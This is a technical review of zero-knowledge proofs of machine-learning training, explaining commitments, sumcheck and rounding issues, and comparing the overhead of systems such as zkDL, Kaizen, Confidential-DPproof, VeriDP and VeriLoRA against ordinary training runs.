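# The cost of cryptographic proofs of training compared with frontier training runs

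## What a proof of training shows and why it costs more than training

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a particular machine-learning model results from running a declared training procedure on a particular dataset. A prover trains the model and produces the certificate, and a verifier checks it. If the check passes, the verifier can be confident in the claim without having seen the model or the data. Researchers have built such proofs since at least 2019, at first for small models and recently for fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters.

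Regulation is one reason for the interest in proofs of training. Rules for the largest AI models often depend on how much computation a training run used, and regulators have only the developer's own report of that amount. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argued that proofs could replace self-reporting. The obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it.

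### The claim, and who learns what

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) states the claim in three parts: the prover has a model that matches a published fingerprint, or commitment; the prover has a dataset that matches another commitment; and running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces that model. The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments and the algorithm's specification, including the number of steps, architecture, learning rate and batch size.

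Such a proof needs the three properties of any zero-knowledge proof, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists as completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. *ZKBoost* (2026), a proof of training for decision-tree models, also requires that anyone who passes the check know a dataset that yields the model.

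How much stays secret depends on the design. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that hides the training examples, the gradients and the optimiser's internal state. The verifier sees only a few fingerprints, the declared budgets and whether the run kept to a stated policy. The training procedure is usually not secret. Balan and colleagues point out that the architecture is part of the public description of what the prover proves, which matters to companies that treat it as a trade secret. They suggest that a regulator could check the proof in private and issue a certificate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs a program and outputs a proof that it ran correctly. The program that checks the training would be public, but it would take the architecture as a private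 input.

A proof of training also covers only the committed dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that someone has authenticated the data and excludes attacks that use a forged dataset from its scope. A developer who removes embarrassing documents before committing to the dataset can train honestly on the rest and produce a valid proof.

### Commitments and Merkle roots

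A commitment must reveal nothing about the data behind it, and it must prevent the prover from later opening it to show different data. Many schemes build commitments from a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short string so that nobody can find two inputs with the same string.

A Merkle root is a single hash that commits the prover to many items. With four items, the prover hashes each one, hashes the first two results together, does the same with the last two, and hashes those two joint hashes together to get the root. To show later that the third item belongs to the root, the prover supplies the item, the hash of the fourth, and the joint hash of the first two. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the original. With a billion items, the prover supplies only about thirty hashes along with the item, so a developer can reveal one training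 example from a huge dataset without revealing the rest.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none gets down to n². In 1977, Freivalds found a way to check a product that takes less work than multiplying the matrices again.

Suppose a prover claims that the product of A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8] is C = [19 22; 43 50], where semicolons separate rows. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, −1), and computes Br = (−1, −1), then A(Br) = (−3, −7). Cr is also (−3, −7), so the claim passes this check without the verifier having to multiply A by B.

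At this size, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the full product. But for n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications and the full product takes n³, so the check saves work when n is large. At n = 16,384, the internal width of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, it takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

A wrong C can pass this check. If the second row of C is changed to (44, 51), C times (1, −1) is still (−3, −7), because the two errors cancel. The vector (1, 0) reveals the error, since the second entry is then 44 on one side and 43 on the other. The verifier therefore has to draw r at random, after the prover has fixed C. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calculates the odds for vectors of zeros and ones. If C is wrong, the difference between AB and C has a non-zero entry in some column k. When the other coordinates of r are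 fixed, at most one of the two possible values of the k-th coordinate makes the row containing that entry cancel to zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. Repeating the check with twenty independent random vectors reduces that probability to below one in a million.

Proof systems do better by working in a finite field. In the simplest case, the field is the whole numbers modulo a prime p, so every result wraps round and stays below p. A check that uses a random vector from such a field accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion for a prime near 2³¹.

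*VeriML* (2019) put this test inside a proof of training and cut the work for each matrix product from the order of n³ to n². It handles division similarly, by having the prover show that the result times the divisor equals the dividend.

### From one product to a whole training run

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update on one batch of data. To prove it, the prover rewrites the step as constraints, which are elementary equations such as a × b = c over the field. The values that satisfy all the constraints (activations, gradients, intermediate sums) form the witness. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover that runs a computationally intensive algorithm on the witness and a verifier that runs one requiring much less computation and no access to the witness.

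Much of that saving comes from the sumcheck protocol. An entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the sum without adding it up. For example, a prover might claim that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. Each term can be written as 1 + 2x + y, where x and y are bits that identify the term.

1. The prover adds up over y and sends the formula 3 + 4x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and sees that they make 10. It then picks a random x, say 5, which turns the claim into 23.
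2. The prover sends the formula for x = 5, which is 11 + y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 11 and 12, and sees that they make 23. It picks a random y, say 3, which turns the claim into 14.
3. The verifier works out 1 + 2x + y once, at x = 5 and y = 3, and gets 14.

A prover who claimed 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so for almost every random x the next round's claim would also be false, and the last evaluation would expose the error. A sum of 2ᵛ terms takes v rounds and, as ZKProof (2020) explains, the verifier evaluates the formula at one point instead of the 2ᵛ needed for direct addition. In a real proof, the prover supplies that last value by opening a commitment. The prover is not spared the work of going through every term, which it does in the first round, and each later round covers half as many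 terms as the one before.

Some functions inside a neural network, such as the exponential in its attention layers, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. A lookup argument avoids this problem by having the parties fix a table of all valid input–output pairs beforehand. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the output of a function of one BF16 number for every possible input.

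Recursion links the proofs of individual training steps. Each new proof covers the latest step and the validity of the previous proof, so the last proof establishes that all the steps are valid. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses recursion in a system called Kaizen, where neither the size of the proof nor the time to check it grows with the number of steps. The prover's work does grow, because it still has to prove each step. A full proof covers every operation of every step. The alternative is a sampled proof, in which the prover commits to the whole run and then proves only the steps, or parts of steps, that the verifier picks at random.

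### Where rounding breaks the test

Everything so far relies on exact arithmetic, but AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. For example, with two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 still gives 10. If the two 0.4s are added first, the total is 10.8, which rounds to 11.

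Freivalds' test fails for this reason. Suppose A is the same as before, B = [5.1 6.2; 7.3 8.4], and every operation is rounded to two significant digits. The chip then returns C = [20 23; 44 53]. With r = (1, −1), C times r is (−3, −9), but A times (B times r) is (−3.3, −7.7), so the verifier rejects a result that the chip computed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this is why the test does not carry over to BF16 training. Sumcheck also depends on exact equality. On graphics processors (GPUs), the same program can also give different results on two runs, because programmers usually cannot control the order in which a GPU adds numbers in parallel.

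Provers commonly get around this by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, which a finite field can hold exactly, and proving that version of the computation instead. Rounding is still a problem. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* gives the example that earlier techniques could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, but not that the product rounds to 2.46. Without rounding, every multiplication adds digits until the numbers outgrow the field, so the prover must add extra constraints to shorten them. Even a sound proof covers only a close fixed-point approximation of the run that took place on the chips.

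Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer to write the floating-point rules directly as constraints, and estimate that each multiplication with its addition needs about 90. One of the many matrix products in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B would then need about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At their assumed speed of a million constraints per second on one GPU, proving that product would take about a year and a half, while the same GPU computes it in milliseconds. They therefore propose to check only a sample of the entries. They also consider converting the floating-point values into very large integers and running Freivalds' test on those. Each operation would then take around 121 times more computation, and a separate pass would have to check the rounding. Nobody yet knows how to link the exact product to the sequence of roundings inside the chip.

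Another approach is to accept results within a tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) does this with random vectors of floating-point numbers, and its chance of missing an error depends on the error's size. This works for catching faulty computation, but a cheating prover can choose errors small enough to pass. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, EUROCRYPT, May 2026) addresses cheating provers. It presents a version of sumcheck in which the verifier accepts nearly consistent answers, with a proof that a large error will probably be caught. But a cheater can shrink an initial error a little in each round, so the smallest error the protocol is guaranteed to catch grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For training, someone would still have to build commitments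 that work with approximate values and find a threshold that separates rounding noise from tampering.

### Why the prover is slow

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, trace the prover's cost to four causes and measure how much each contributes in six existing provers.

One reason a proof costs more than training is that it uses different arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have circuits for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proof systems compute with field elements, which are about 256 bits wide in many systems and 31 to 64 bits in newer ones, and a 256-bit modular multiplication takes many smaller integer operations. GPU provers run these operations almost entirely on the chip's general integer units. Until very recently, they did not use the matrix circuits that make the chip expensive, even though they ran on the same rented chips as training.

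The witness is also very large, because a proof must account for all the intermediate values that ordinary training discards after use. For one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the main weights unchanged, a prover for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The model itself takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The job fits on one 80-gigabyte card only because the prover processes the layers one at a time. Many general-purpose provers cannot split the work this way. Garg and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory at 2,000 data points.

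The prover also has to commit to all this material, either by encoding and hashing it or by running a long elliptic-curve computation on it. Xia and colleagues cite a scheme that takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 gigabytes of data.

The last of the four is moving data. When the witness is too large for the GPU's memory, the prover moves it out and later loads it back to answer queries. This took at most 8% of proving time where the team could measure it. Memory capacity was more of a hard limit, since a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte card but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

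No single fix removes all of this overhead, because the slowest step differs from system to system. Witness generation took between almost none and 44% of the proving time. Xia and colleagues also review a GPU design that made sumcheck nearly eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster, because the commitments became the bottleneck.

### The overhead multiple and its pitfalls

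The overhead multiple is the chip-time needed to prove a computation divided by the chip-time needed to run it without a proof on the same hardware. A multiple of 1,000 means that a computation of one GPU-hour takes 1,000 GPU-hours to prove. Published multiples depend heavily on what is counted in each of the two chip-times.

Garg and colleagues are unusual in reporting two times for training their model without a proof, about 1 second in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof requires. The last phase of their proof took 518 seconds, which is about 518 times the first figure and 45 times the second. Including the earlier phase that checks the data raises these multiples to roughly 4,200 and 370. Ordinary arithmetic is the right baseline for estimating what a proof adds to a developer's bill, since nobody would train in a 128-bit field except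 to produce a proof.

Proving looks less expensive relative to training when the training baseline is slow. Xia and colleagues measured a prover of privacy-preserving training that took only 92 times as long as plain training on a CPU. But the model had 17 parameters, and the plain step took about a millisecond, nearly all of it presumably software overhead. Such a figure does not carry over to GPUs either. Moving from a CPU to a GPU speeds up different cryptographic operations by different factors, which start at 1.7 and span three orders of magnitude, so the ratio between proving and training also changes. Developers train large models on GPUs or similar accelerators, so the baseline has to be the same computation run on that hardware.

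The baseline also has to include the whole computation. For VeriLoRA, a prover for low-rank fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues report that proving takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as training, while VeriLoRA's developers report about 1,000 times. The highest figure comes from a proof that took 253 seconds for one step on 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with a 7-billion-parameter model. Dividing 253 seconds by 11,100 gives 23 milliseconds for the step without a proof. But the forward pass alone takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute), and the GPU used, an Nvidia A100, needs at least 90 milliseconds for that at peak speed. The baseline can hardly have been a full step, so the developers' figure looks closer to the truth.

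The same division suggests that the multiples reported for zkLLM, a prover for forward passes, are instead too low. These multiples, 249 and 341, are based on proving one of the model's 32 layers, but the implied plain time of 0.19 seconds at 2,048 tokens is about right for the entire model. If the proof of one layer was compared with a run of all 32, the like-for-like multiple is closer to 8,000.

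Proving time for training is best compared per sequence or per step, because training processes whole sequences at once. Per-token figures from text generation can be much higher. A language model writes one token at a time, and a prover that handles each new token separately has to prove the growing text again for each one. For a small model with 270 million parameters, Xia and colleagues measured 270 seconds to prove one pass over a 64-token prompt, and 1,319 seconds to prove the prompt and 512 generated tokens together. Separate proofs for those 512 tokens, at 270 seconds or more each, would take over a hundred times as long.

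Xia and colleagues exclude setup and the verifier's time from their multiples and report both separately. For the 270-million-parameter model, the one-off setup took 295 to 460 seconds, longer than the proof for a short prompt. Checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14–31% as long as producing it. Leaving setup out is reasonable when the prover can commit to fixed weights once and use that commitment for thousands of proofs, as when a finished model answers questions or fine-tuning leaves the main weights unchanged. Pretraining changes every weight at every step, so a full proof of pretraining requires computing new weight commitments each time.

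## Proofs for small models: logistic regression, zkDL and Kaizen

In 2023 and 2024, researchers extended full proofs of training from a model with about a thousand weights to neural networks with ten million. The arithmetic in these models is mostly multiplication and addition, which sumcheck handles well. Most of the design work went into rounding, the functions between layers, and combining the proofs of many training steps.

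### Logistic regression with 512 simulated parties

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in wide use. It multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Garg and colleagues presented a proof of training for such a model at the computer security conference ACM CCS in 2023. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, and training made one pass over it in 256 steps, each using a batch of 1,024 records.

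Each fixed-point multiplication produces surplus digits, and a finite field has no efficient operation for cutting them off. Garg and colleagues borrowed a method from secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties compute on data that none of them can see. Each party holds a share of every number. A share looks random on its own, and the parties can recover the number only by combining enough shares.

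Suppose the parties hold shares of 24,642, which stands for 2.4642, and want to drop the last two digits. They also hold shares of a random mask, say 50,317, and separate shares of its last two digits, 17. They add the mask to the number and reveal only the total, 74,959. Its last two digits are 59, and 59 − 17 = 42, so the parties can subtract 42 from the number and divide by 100 using only their shares. The result is 246, or 2.46. If the mask ends in 58 or more, the addition carries and the result is 2.47, so the rounding is partly random and the prover has to commit to the masks before training. A mask also has to be far larger than the number it hides, which is why the proof needs a 128-bit field.

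A proof of training has only one prover, so the prover simulates all the parties, a technique called MPC-in-the-head. Here it simulates 512 parties and commits to a record of what each one sent and received. The verifier then picks about 64 parties at random, and the prover opens their records, which are too few to reveal the data. To get a wrong result accepted, the prover would have to falsify more than half of the records, and the chance that the verifier's picks would miss all the false ones is about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

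On its own, this technique produces a proof about as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues reduce the size by keeping the parties' shares of the dataset unopened and having the prover use sumcheck and hash-based commitments to show that each opened party multiplied its shares correctly. They also simplify the model, replacing the smooth curve that turns the total into a probability with three straight pieces: 0 for totals below −1/2, the total plus 1/2 for totals between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 for totals above 1/2. The proof therefore covers a slightly different algorithm from ordinary logistic regression, though earlier work found that changes of this kind reduced accuracy only slightly.

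The prover's work has three phases:

- **Offline phase.** The prover generates the masks and other random values and proves that they have the right form. It can do this before it has any data. Garg and colleagues did not implement this phase and only estimated that it adds less than 140 MB to the proof.
- **Data checks.** The prover shows that the parties' shares match the committed dataset. This took 3,690 seconds and added 5.3 MB. A developer who trains another model on the same data can reuse the result.
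- **Online phase.** The prover proves the training itself, which took 518 seconds and added 196 MB.

The verifier needed 2.5 seconds for the data checks and 24 seconds for the online phase. All of this ran in a single thread on a Google Cloud server with 512 GB of memory. Garg and colleagues expect a version that loads the data in pieces to run on an ordinary laptop.

The complete proof is less than 350 MB, which the paper compares with a 4 GB dataset. The comparison slightly favors the proof, because 4 GB works out at 16 bytes per number, the size of a 128-bit field element. The same records would take up about 1 GB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The online part of the proof also grows by about 765 kB per training batch, so ten passes over the data would bring that part to nearly 2 GB.

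*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives a much lower time of 72 seconds for training and proving one pass. The published phase times rule this out, since the online phase alone took 518 seconds. With the data checks, the total is 4,208 seconds, or about 70 minutes, so the 72 was probably meant to be in minutes. (The same sentence gives the batch size as 2014 instead of 1024.) The paper's own method, in which an auditor repeats the training, took 7 seconds on this task. That is about 10 times faster than a 72-second proof, but 600 times faster than a 70-minute one.

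### Neural networks: proving many steps together

A neural network has many layers of such weighted sums, with a non-linear function between them. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved training steps for a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million parameters. The network was fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. It learned to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten categories.

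The function between its layers is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. During the backward pass, ReLU leaves the gradient unchanged where the number was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Testing whether a number is negative is hard using only additions and multiplications, so earlier provers often replaced ReLU with a polynomial such as squaring, which changes the network.

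In zkDL, the prover keeps ReLU and commits to the binary digits of each number. With four digits, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, because the leading digit counts as −8. If b is the leading digit, ReLU's output is (1 − b) times the number, which gives 5 for 5 and 0 for −3. The outgoing gradient is likewise (1 − b) times the incoming one. Sumcheck can verify both products. The prover must also show that every committed digit d satisfies d × (d − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. The prover uses the same digits for rounding. zkDL stores each number multiplied by 2¹⁶, so a product of two such numbers has 16 surplus binary digits, which the prover can drop once it has committed to each of them.

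Committing to these digits makes it possible to prove the layers in any order. A sumcheck-based proof normally has to work back through the layers one at a time, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. In zkDL, commitments fix the values on both sides of each ReLU, so the proof of one layer no longer depends on the proof of its neighbour. The proofs of consecutive training steps also become independent, because the prover commits to the weights before and after each update. Training still has to run in order, but once it has finished, the prover can stack all matrix products of the same size, from different layers and steps, and prove them together. The verifier picks random coefficients, and a single sumcheck covers the combination of all the products weighted by those coefficients. If any product is wrong, the combination is almost certainly wrong too. Doubling the number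 of products adds only one round to the sumcheck.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The figures below are averages per training step with a batch size of 64.

| What the prover combines | Proving time | Checking time | Size of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one operation at a time) | 49 s | 46 s | 750 kB |
| All layers of 1 step | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 kB |
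| All layers of 4 steps | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 120 kB |
| All layers of 16 steps | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 kB |
| All layers of 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB |

The paper's headline result, a proof in less than a second per update, is therefore an average over groups of at least 16 steps. A developer who wanted a separate proof after every step would wait 6.2 seconds for each. Stacking helps because a GPU is mostly idle when it proves small operations one after another, but it does not reduce the theoretical amount of proving work. Beyond 16 steps there is no further gain because the GPU runs out of memory and has to move data in and out. The prover also has to keep the weights from every step in the group, which take up about 43 GB for 1,024 steps of this network at 32 bits per weight.

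Proving time hardly changes with the batch size. When steps are proved in groups of 16, it is 0.83 seconds for a batch of 16 images and 0.84 seconds for a batch of 64. The prover probably spends most of this time committing to the 10 million weights and their gradients, which it has to do at every step whatever the batch size. Larger batches therefore need less proving time per image.

By a rough count of operations, proving the step in 0.84 seconds takes between 800 and 4,000 times as long as running it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each image, so a step on 64 images takes about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP. An A100 can perform up to 19.5 × 10¹² ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so it would need at least 0.2 milliseconds. A realistic time is perhaps 1 millisecond, because a network this small cannot keep the chip busy.

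By the same estimate, the verifier does more work than the original training took. Even when steps are checked in groups of 1,024, verification takes 0.19 seconds per step, at least 190 times as long as the step itself. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the verification procedure, which is mostly sequential and uses a GPU inefficiently. Anyone who has the data and weights could repeat the training faster than they could check the proof, so for a network of this size, the benefit of zkDL is that the developer can keep the data and weights secret.

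### Chaining the steps

In zkDL, total proof size and checking time still grow with the number of training steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (February 2024) introduced Kaizen, which avoids that growth through recursion.

Suppose the prover has just run step 100, which turned the weights w₉₉ into w₁₀₀. It makes a sumcheck-based proof that it knows weights w₉₉ and a batch from the committed dataset that together produce w₁₀₀. The same proof shows that the prover knows a valid proof for w₉₉. To show this, the prover writes the verifier's checks as constraints and proves that the old proof passes them. The proof for w₉₉ covers w₉₈ in the same way, and so on back to the starting weights.

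Recursion adds work to every step, because the prover has to prove the checking as well as the training. The checking procedure must therefore take few constraints to express. Sumcheck rounds take few, but opening a commitment can take many, so Kaizen uses commitments that the prover can merge from one step to the next. Recursion also gives the prover a complete proof after each step, so it can stop as soon as the model is good enough, without deciding in advance how long to train.

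The test model was a simplified version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million parameters. At a batch size of 16, the February 2024 version of the paper reports 22 minutes of proving time per step, the figure that Srivastava and colleagues quote. It also reports that a general-purpose recursive prover would take almost 16 hours for the same step, 43 times as long as Kaizen, and use at least 224 times as much additional memory. Kaizen's proof in that version was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify. The final version of the paper reports a shorter proving time of 15 minutes per step.

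CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 3,125 batches of 16. Proving each batch takes 15 minutes, so proving one pass over the images takes 781 hours, or about 33 days. Training usually takes many passes. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, trained a larger image network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes to reach an accuracy of 90.7%. Proving 100 passes with Kaizen would take almost nine years on the same machine.

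At zkDL's speed for batches of 16, proving a pass of 3,125 steps would take about 43 minutes. Checking the proof would take more than nine minutes, even with the steps checked in groups of 1,024, while Kaizen's verifier would take a tenth of a second.

### A thousandfold gap at the same parameter count

At a batch size of 16, Kaizen takes 900 seconds per step, about 1,100 times as long as zkDL, which takes 0.83 seconds. Both networks have about 10 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor measure of how much there is to prove.

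In zkDL's network, each weight is used in one multiplication per image during the forward pass. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, so it slides small grids of weights across the image and reuses each weight at every position. The first layer has 1,024 positions for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels. The table compares the two networks, assuming that Kaizen's version of VGG-11 has the usual layout for images of this size.

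| | zkDL's network | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10.5 million | about 10 million |
| ReLU outputs per image | 8,192 | about 150,000 |
| FLOP per step, batch size 16 | about 1 × 10⁹ | about 15 × 10⁹ |
| Proving time per step | 0.83 s | 900 s |

VGG-11 thus needs about 15 times as much arithmetic per step and has about 18 times as many ReLU outputs, which leaves a factor of roughly 70 to explain. Part of it is hardware, because zkDL's prover runs on a GPU and Kaizen's runs on CPUs. Another part is stacking, because zkDL's time is an average over 16 steps proved together. Proving a single step by itself takes 6 seconds, about seven times as long. Kaizen proves each step separately and also has to prove that the previous proof was valid. These effects are hard to separate because they overlap. Stacking helps zkDL mainly by filling a GPU, and VGG-11's larger workload would fill it better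 even without stacking. Together, though, the effects are large enough that the underlying cryptography need not differ in speed by anything close to a factor of a thousand.

Kaizen's overhead multiple depends on how fast a CPU would run the training step without a proof. A server CPU that sustains between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP per second would take 15 to 150 milliseconds for the step's 15 × 10⁹ FLOP, which puts the multiple between 6,000 and 60,000. In practice, a developer would train on a GPU, where the step takes about a millisecond. Proving the step with Kaizen takes nearly a million times as long. That ratio compares different chips, so it measures the delay a developer would notice, not the overhead of the cryptography.

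Srivastava and colleagues report a far smaller ratio of 220 between Kaizen's time per step and that of their own method on VGG-11. But their method's 6 seconds per step include training at extra precision, logging rounding decisions and an auditor repeating the step. Plain training is much faster, so the ratio doesn't measure Kaizen's overhead over plain training.

Dividing proving time by the FLOP in the plain computation gives a common measure for all three systems. Garg and colleagues' proof takes 4,208 seconds for a pass of about 10⁹ FLOP, or about 4 microseconds per FLOP on one CPU thread. Kaizen takes about 60 nanoseconds per FLOP, and zkDL, at a batch size of 64, takes about 0.2 nanoseconds on its GPU. Much of that improvement comes from more powerful hardware.

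In all three systems, the prover's work still grows with the number of training steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that this is inherent in proving training step by step. They instead prove that the finished model is close to the optimum.

### Proofs that training protected privacy

Sometimes an outsider wants to check the training procedure itself. For example, a hospital that trains a model on patient records may promise that the model reveals almost nothing about any one patient. Differential privacy is the standard way to make such a promise precise. It requires that any two datasets that differ in one example be almost equally likely to produce a model in any given set of possible models. The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.55, the factor is about 1.7.

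Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a variant of ordinary training. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. The developer then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights with the result. The limit and the noise hide the influence of any single example.

An auditor cannot determine ε from the finished model. Attacking the model to see what leaks gives only a lower bound on ε, because a better attack might reveal more. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured ε = 1.6 for a model whose theoretical guarantee was 8. Developers also have a reason to cheat, since noise makes models less accurate. *Confidential-DPproof* therefore provides a proof that the developer followed DP-SGD at every step, with the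 agreed noise level, gradient limit, batch size and number of steps.

The prover first commits to the dataset. For each bit of data, the prover holds a tag and the auditor holds a matching key. The auditor also holds a secret number, Δ, which is the same for every bit. If the bit is 0, the tag equals the key. If the bit is 1, the tag is the key combined with Δ. To change a bit later, the prover would need the other tag, which it cannot work out without knowing Δ. This method takes little computation, but only an auditor who holds the keys can check the proof.

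Randomness needs protection too, because a dishonest prover could choose unusually small noise, or train many times with different random seeds and keep the most accurate model. To prevent this, the prover commits to a random value k, the auditor replies with a random value r, and the seed is the exclusive-or of the two. This has a 1 wherever their bits differ, so if k is 1011 and r is 0110, the seed is 1101. The prover cannot control the seed because it commits to k before seeing r, and the auditor never learns the seed because k stays hidden. The seed determines all the noise and the order of the examples.

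Shamsabadi and colleagues trained and certified a CIFAR-10 model with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in about 100 hours. That is less than the month Kaizen takes for a single pass, but the trained part of the model was presumably much smaller. Networks trained from scratch under such strict privacy are usually far less accurate, so the proof most likely covers a small classifier that takes its inputs from a network already trained on other images. Garg and colleagues suggest using their proof of logistic regression in the same way.

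The formula behind the certificate's ε also doesn't quite match the training procedure. The prover shuffles the examples and divides them into batches, but the formula assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which is common in practice. The proof shows that the developer ran the agreed procedure, but the value of ε still depends on a mathematical analysis that the proof doesn't cover.

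*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies recursion to the same problem, proving each training step separately. Confidential-DPproof treats the entire run as one large computation, so its proof size and checking time grow with the number of steps. VeriDP's final proof is 3 to 4 kB, and anyone can check it in 2 to 5 milliseconds.

DP-SGD needs normally distributed noise for every parameter at every step. To generate it, VeriDP's prover starts from two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1 and computes √(−2 ln u) × cos(2πv). This calculation is awkward to prove because a finite field doesn't directly provide square roots, logarithms or cosines. The prover has to prove it along with the gradients and the update.

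Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that proving each step separately is also safer in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data. They say a participant could add too little noise in the early rounds and still pass a single check at the end. It is hard to see how that would work against Confidential-DPproof, whose proof covers the noise at every step and would fail if any step were bad. VeriDP's real advantage here is that the other participants can check an update before adding it to the shared model, so they find a faulty one immediately and know who sent it.

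VeriDP's proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Xia and colleagues list it at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one CPU core, for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds, one pass over CIFAR-10 would take about five days. Xia and colleagues say VeriDP's main limit is memory, so time may not be what stops it from handling larger models.

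## Proofs for billion-parameter language models: fine-tuning steps and forward passes

The networks described so far have at most about 11 million parameters, and even a small language model has hundreds of millions. Since 2024, researchers have built provers for language models with billions of parameters. These provers cover the forward pass, which turns a text into predictions of the next word, and low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task with little compute. Pretraining consists largely of the same operations, so these provers give the best available evidence of the resources needed to prove it.

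### Why low-rank fine-tuning is the easiest training to prove

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical records. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. In Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, many of the weight matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), the two together hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W.

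Because W stays the same, the prover can commit to it once and reuse that commitment at every step. The prover also has less arithmetic to prove. Ordinary training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 for the forward pass, 2 to carry the gradients back through the layers, and 2 to compute each weight's update. LoRA needs the last part only for B and A, which saves about a third of the total. The rest remains because both the forward and backward passes still go through the original weights.

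A proof of LoRA fine-tuning takes the base model's weights as given. It can show that a company fine-tuned a model on declared data, but not how the base model was trained.

### VeriLoRA

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the LoRA prover now called VeriLoRA. For each step, the prover proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of the LoRA matrices B and A. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for most other operations.

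The hardest of these is softmax, which attention layers use to turn a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. VeriLoRA's prover avoids the division by subtracting the same amount from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1. It then splits each exponent into digits. For example, e^−3.47 is e^−3 × e^−0.4 × e^−0.07, so three tables with ten entries each can replace one table with a thousand. VeriLoRA uses five tables with 65,536 entries each. A single table for the same range would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

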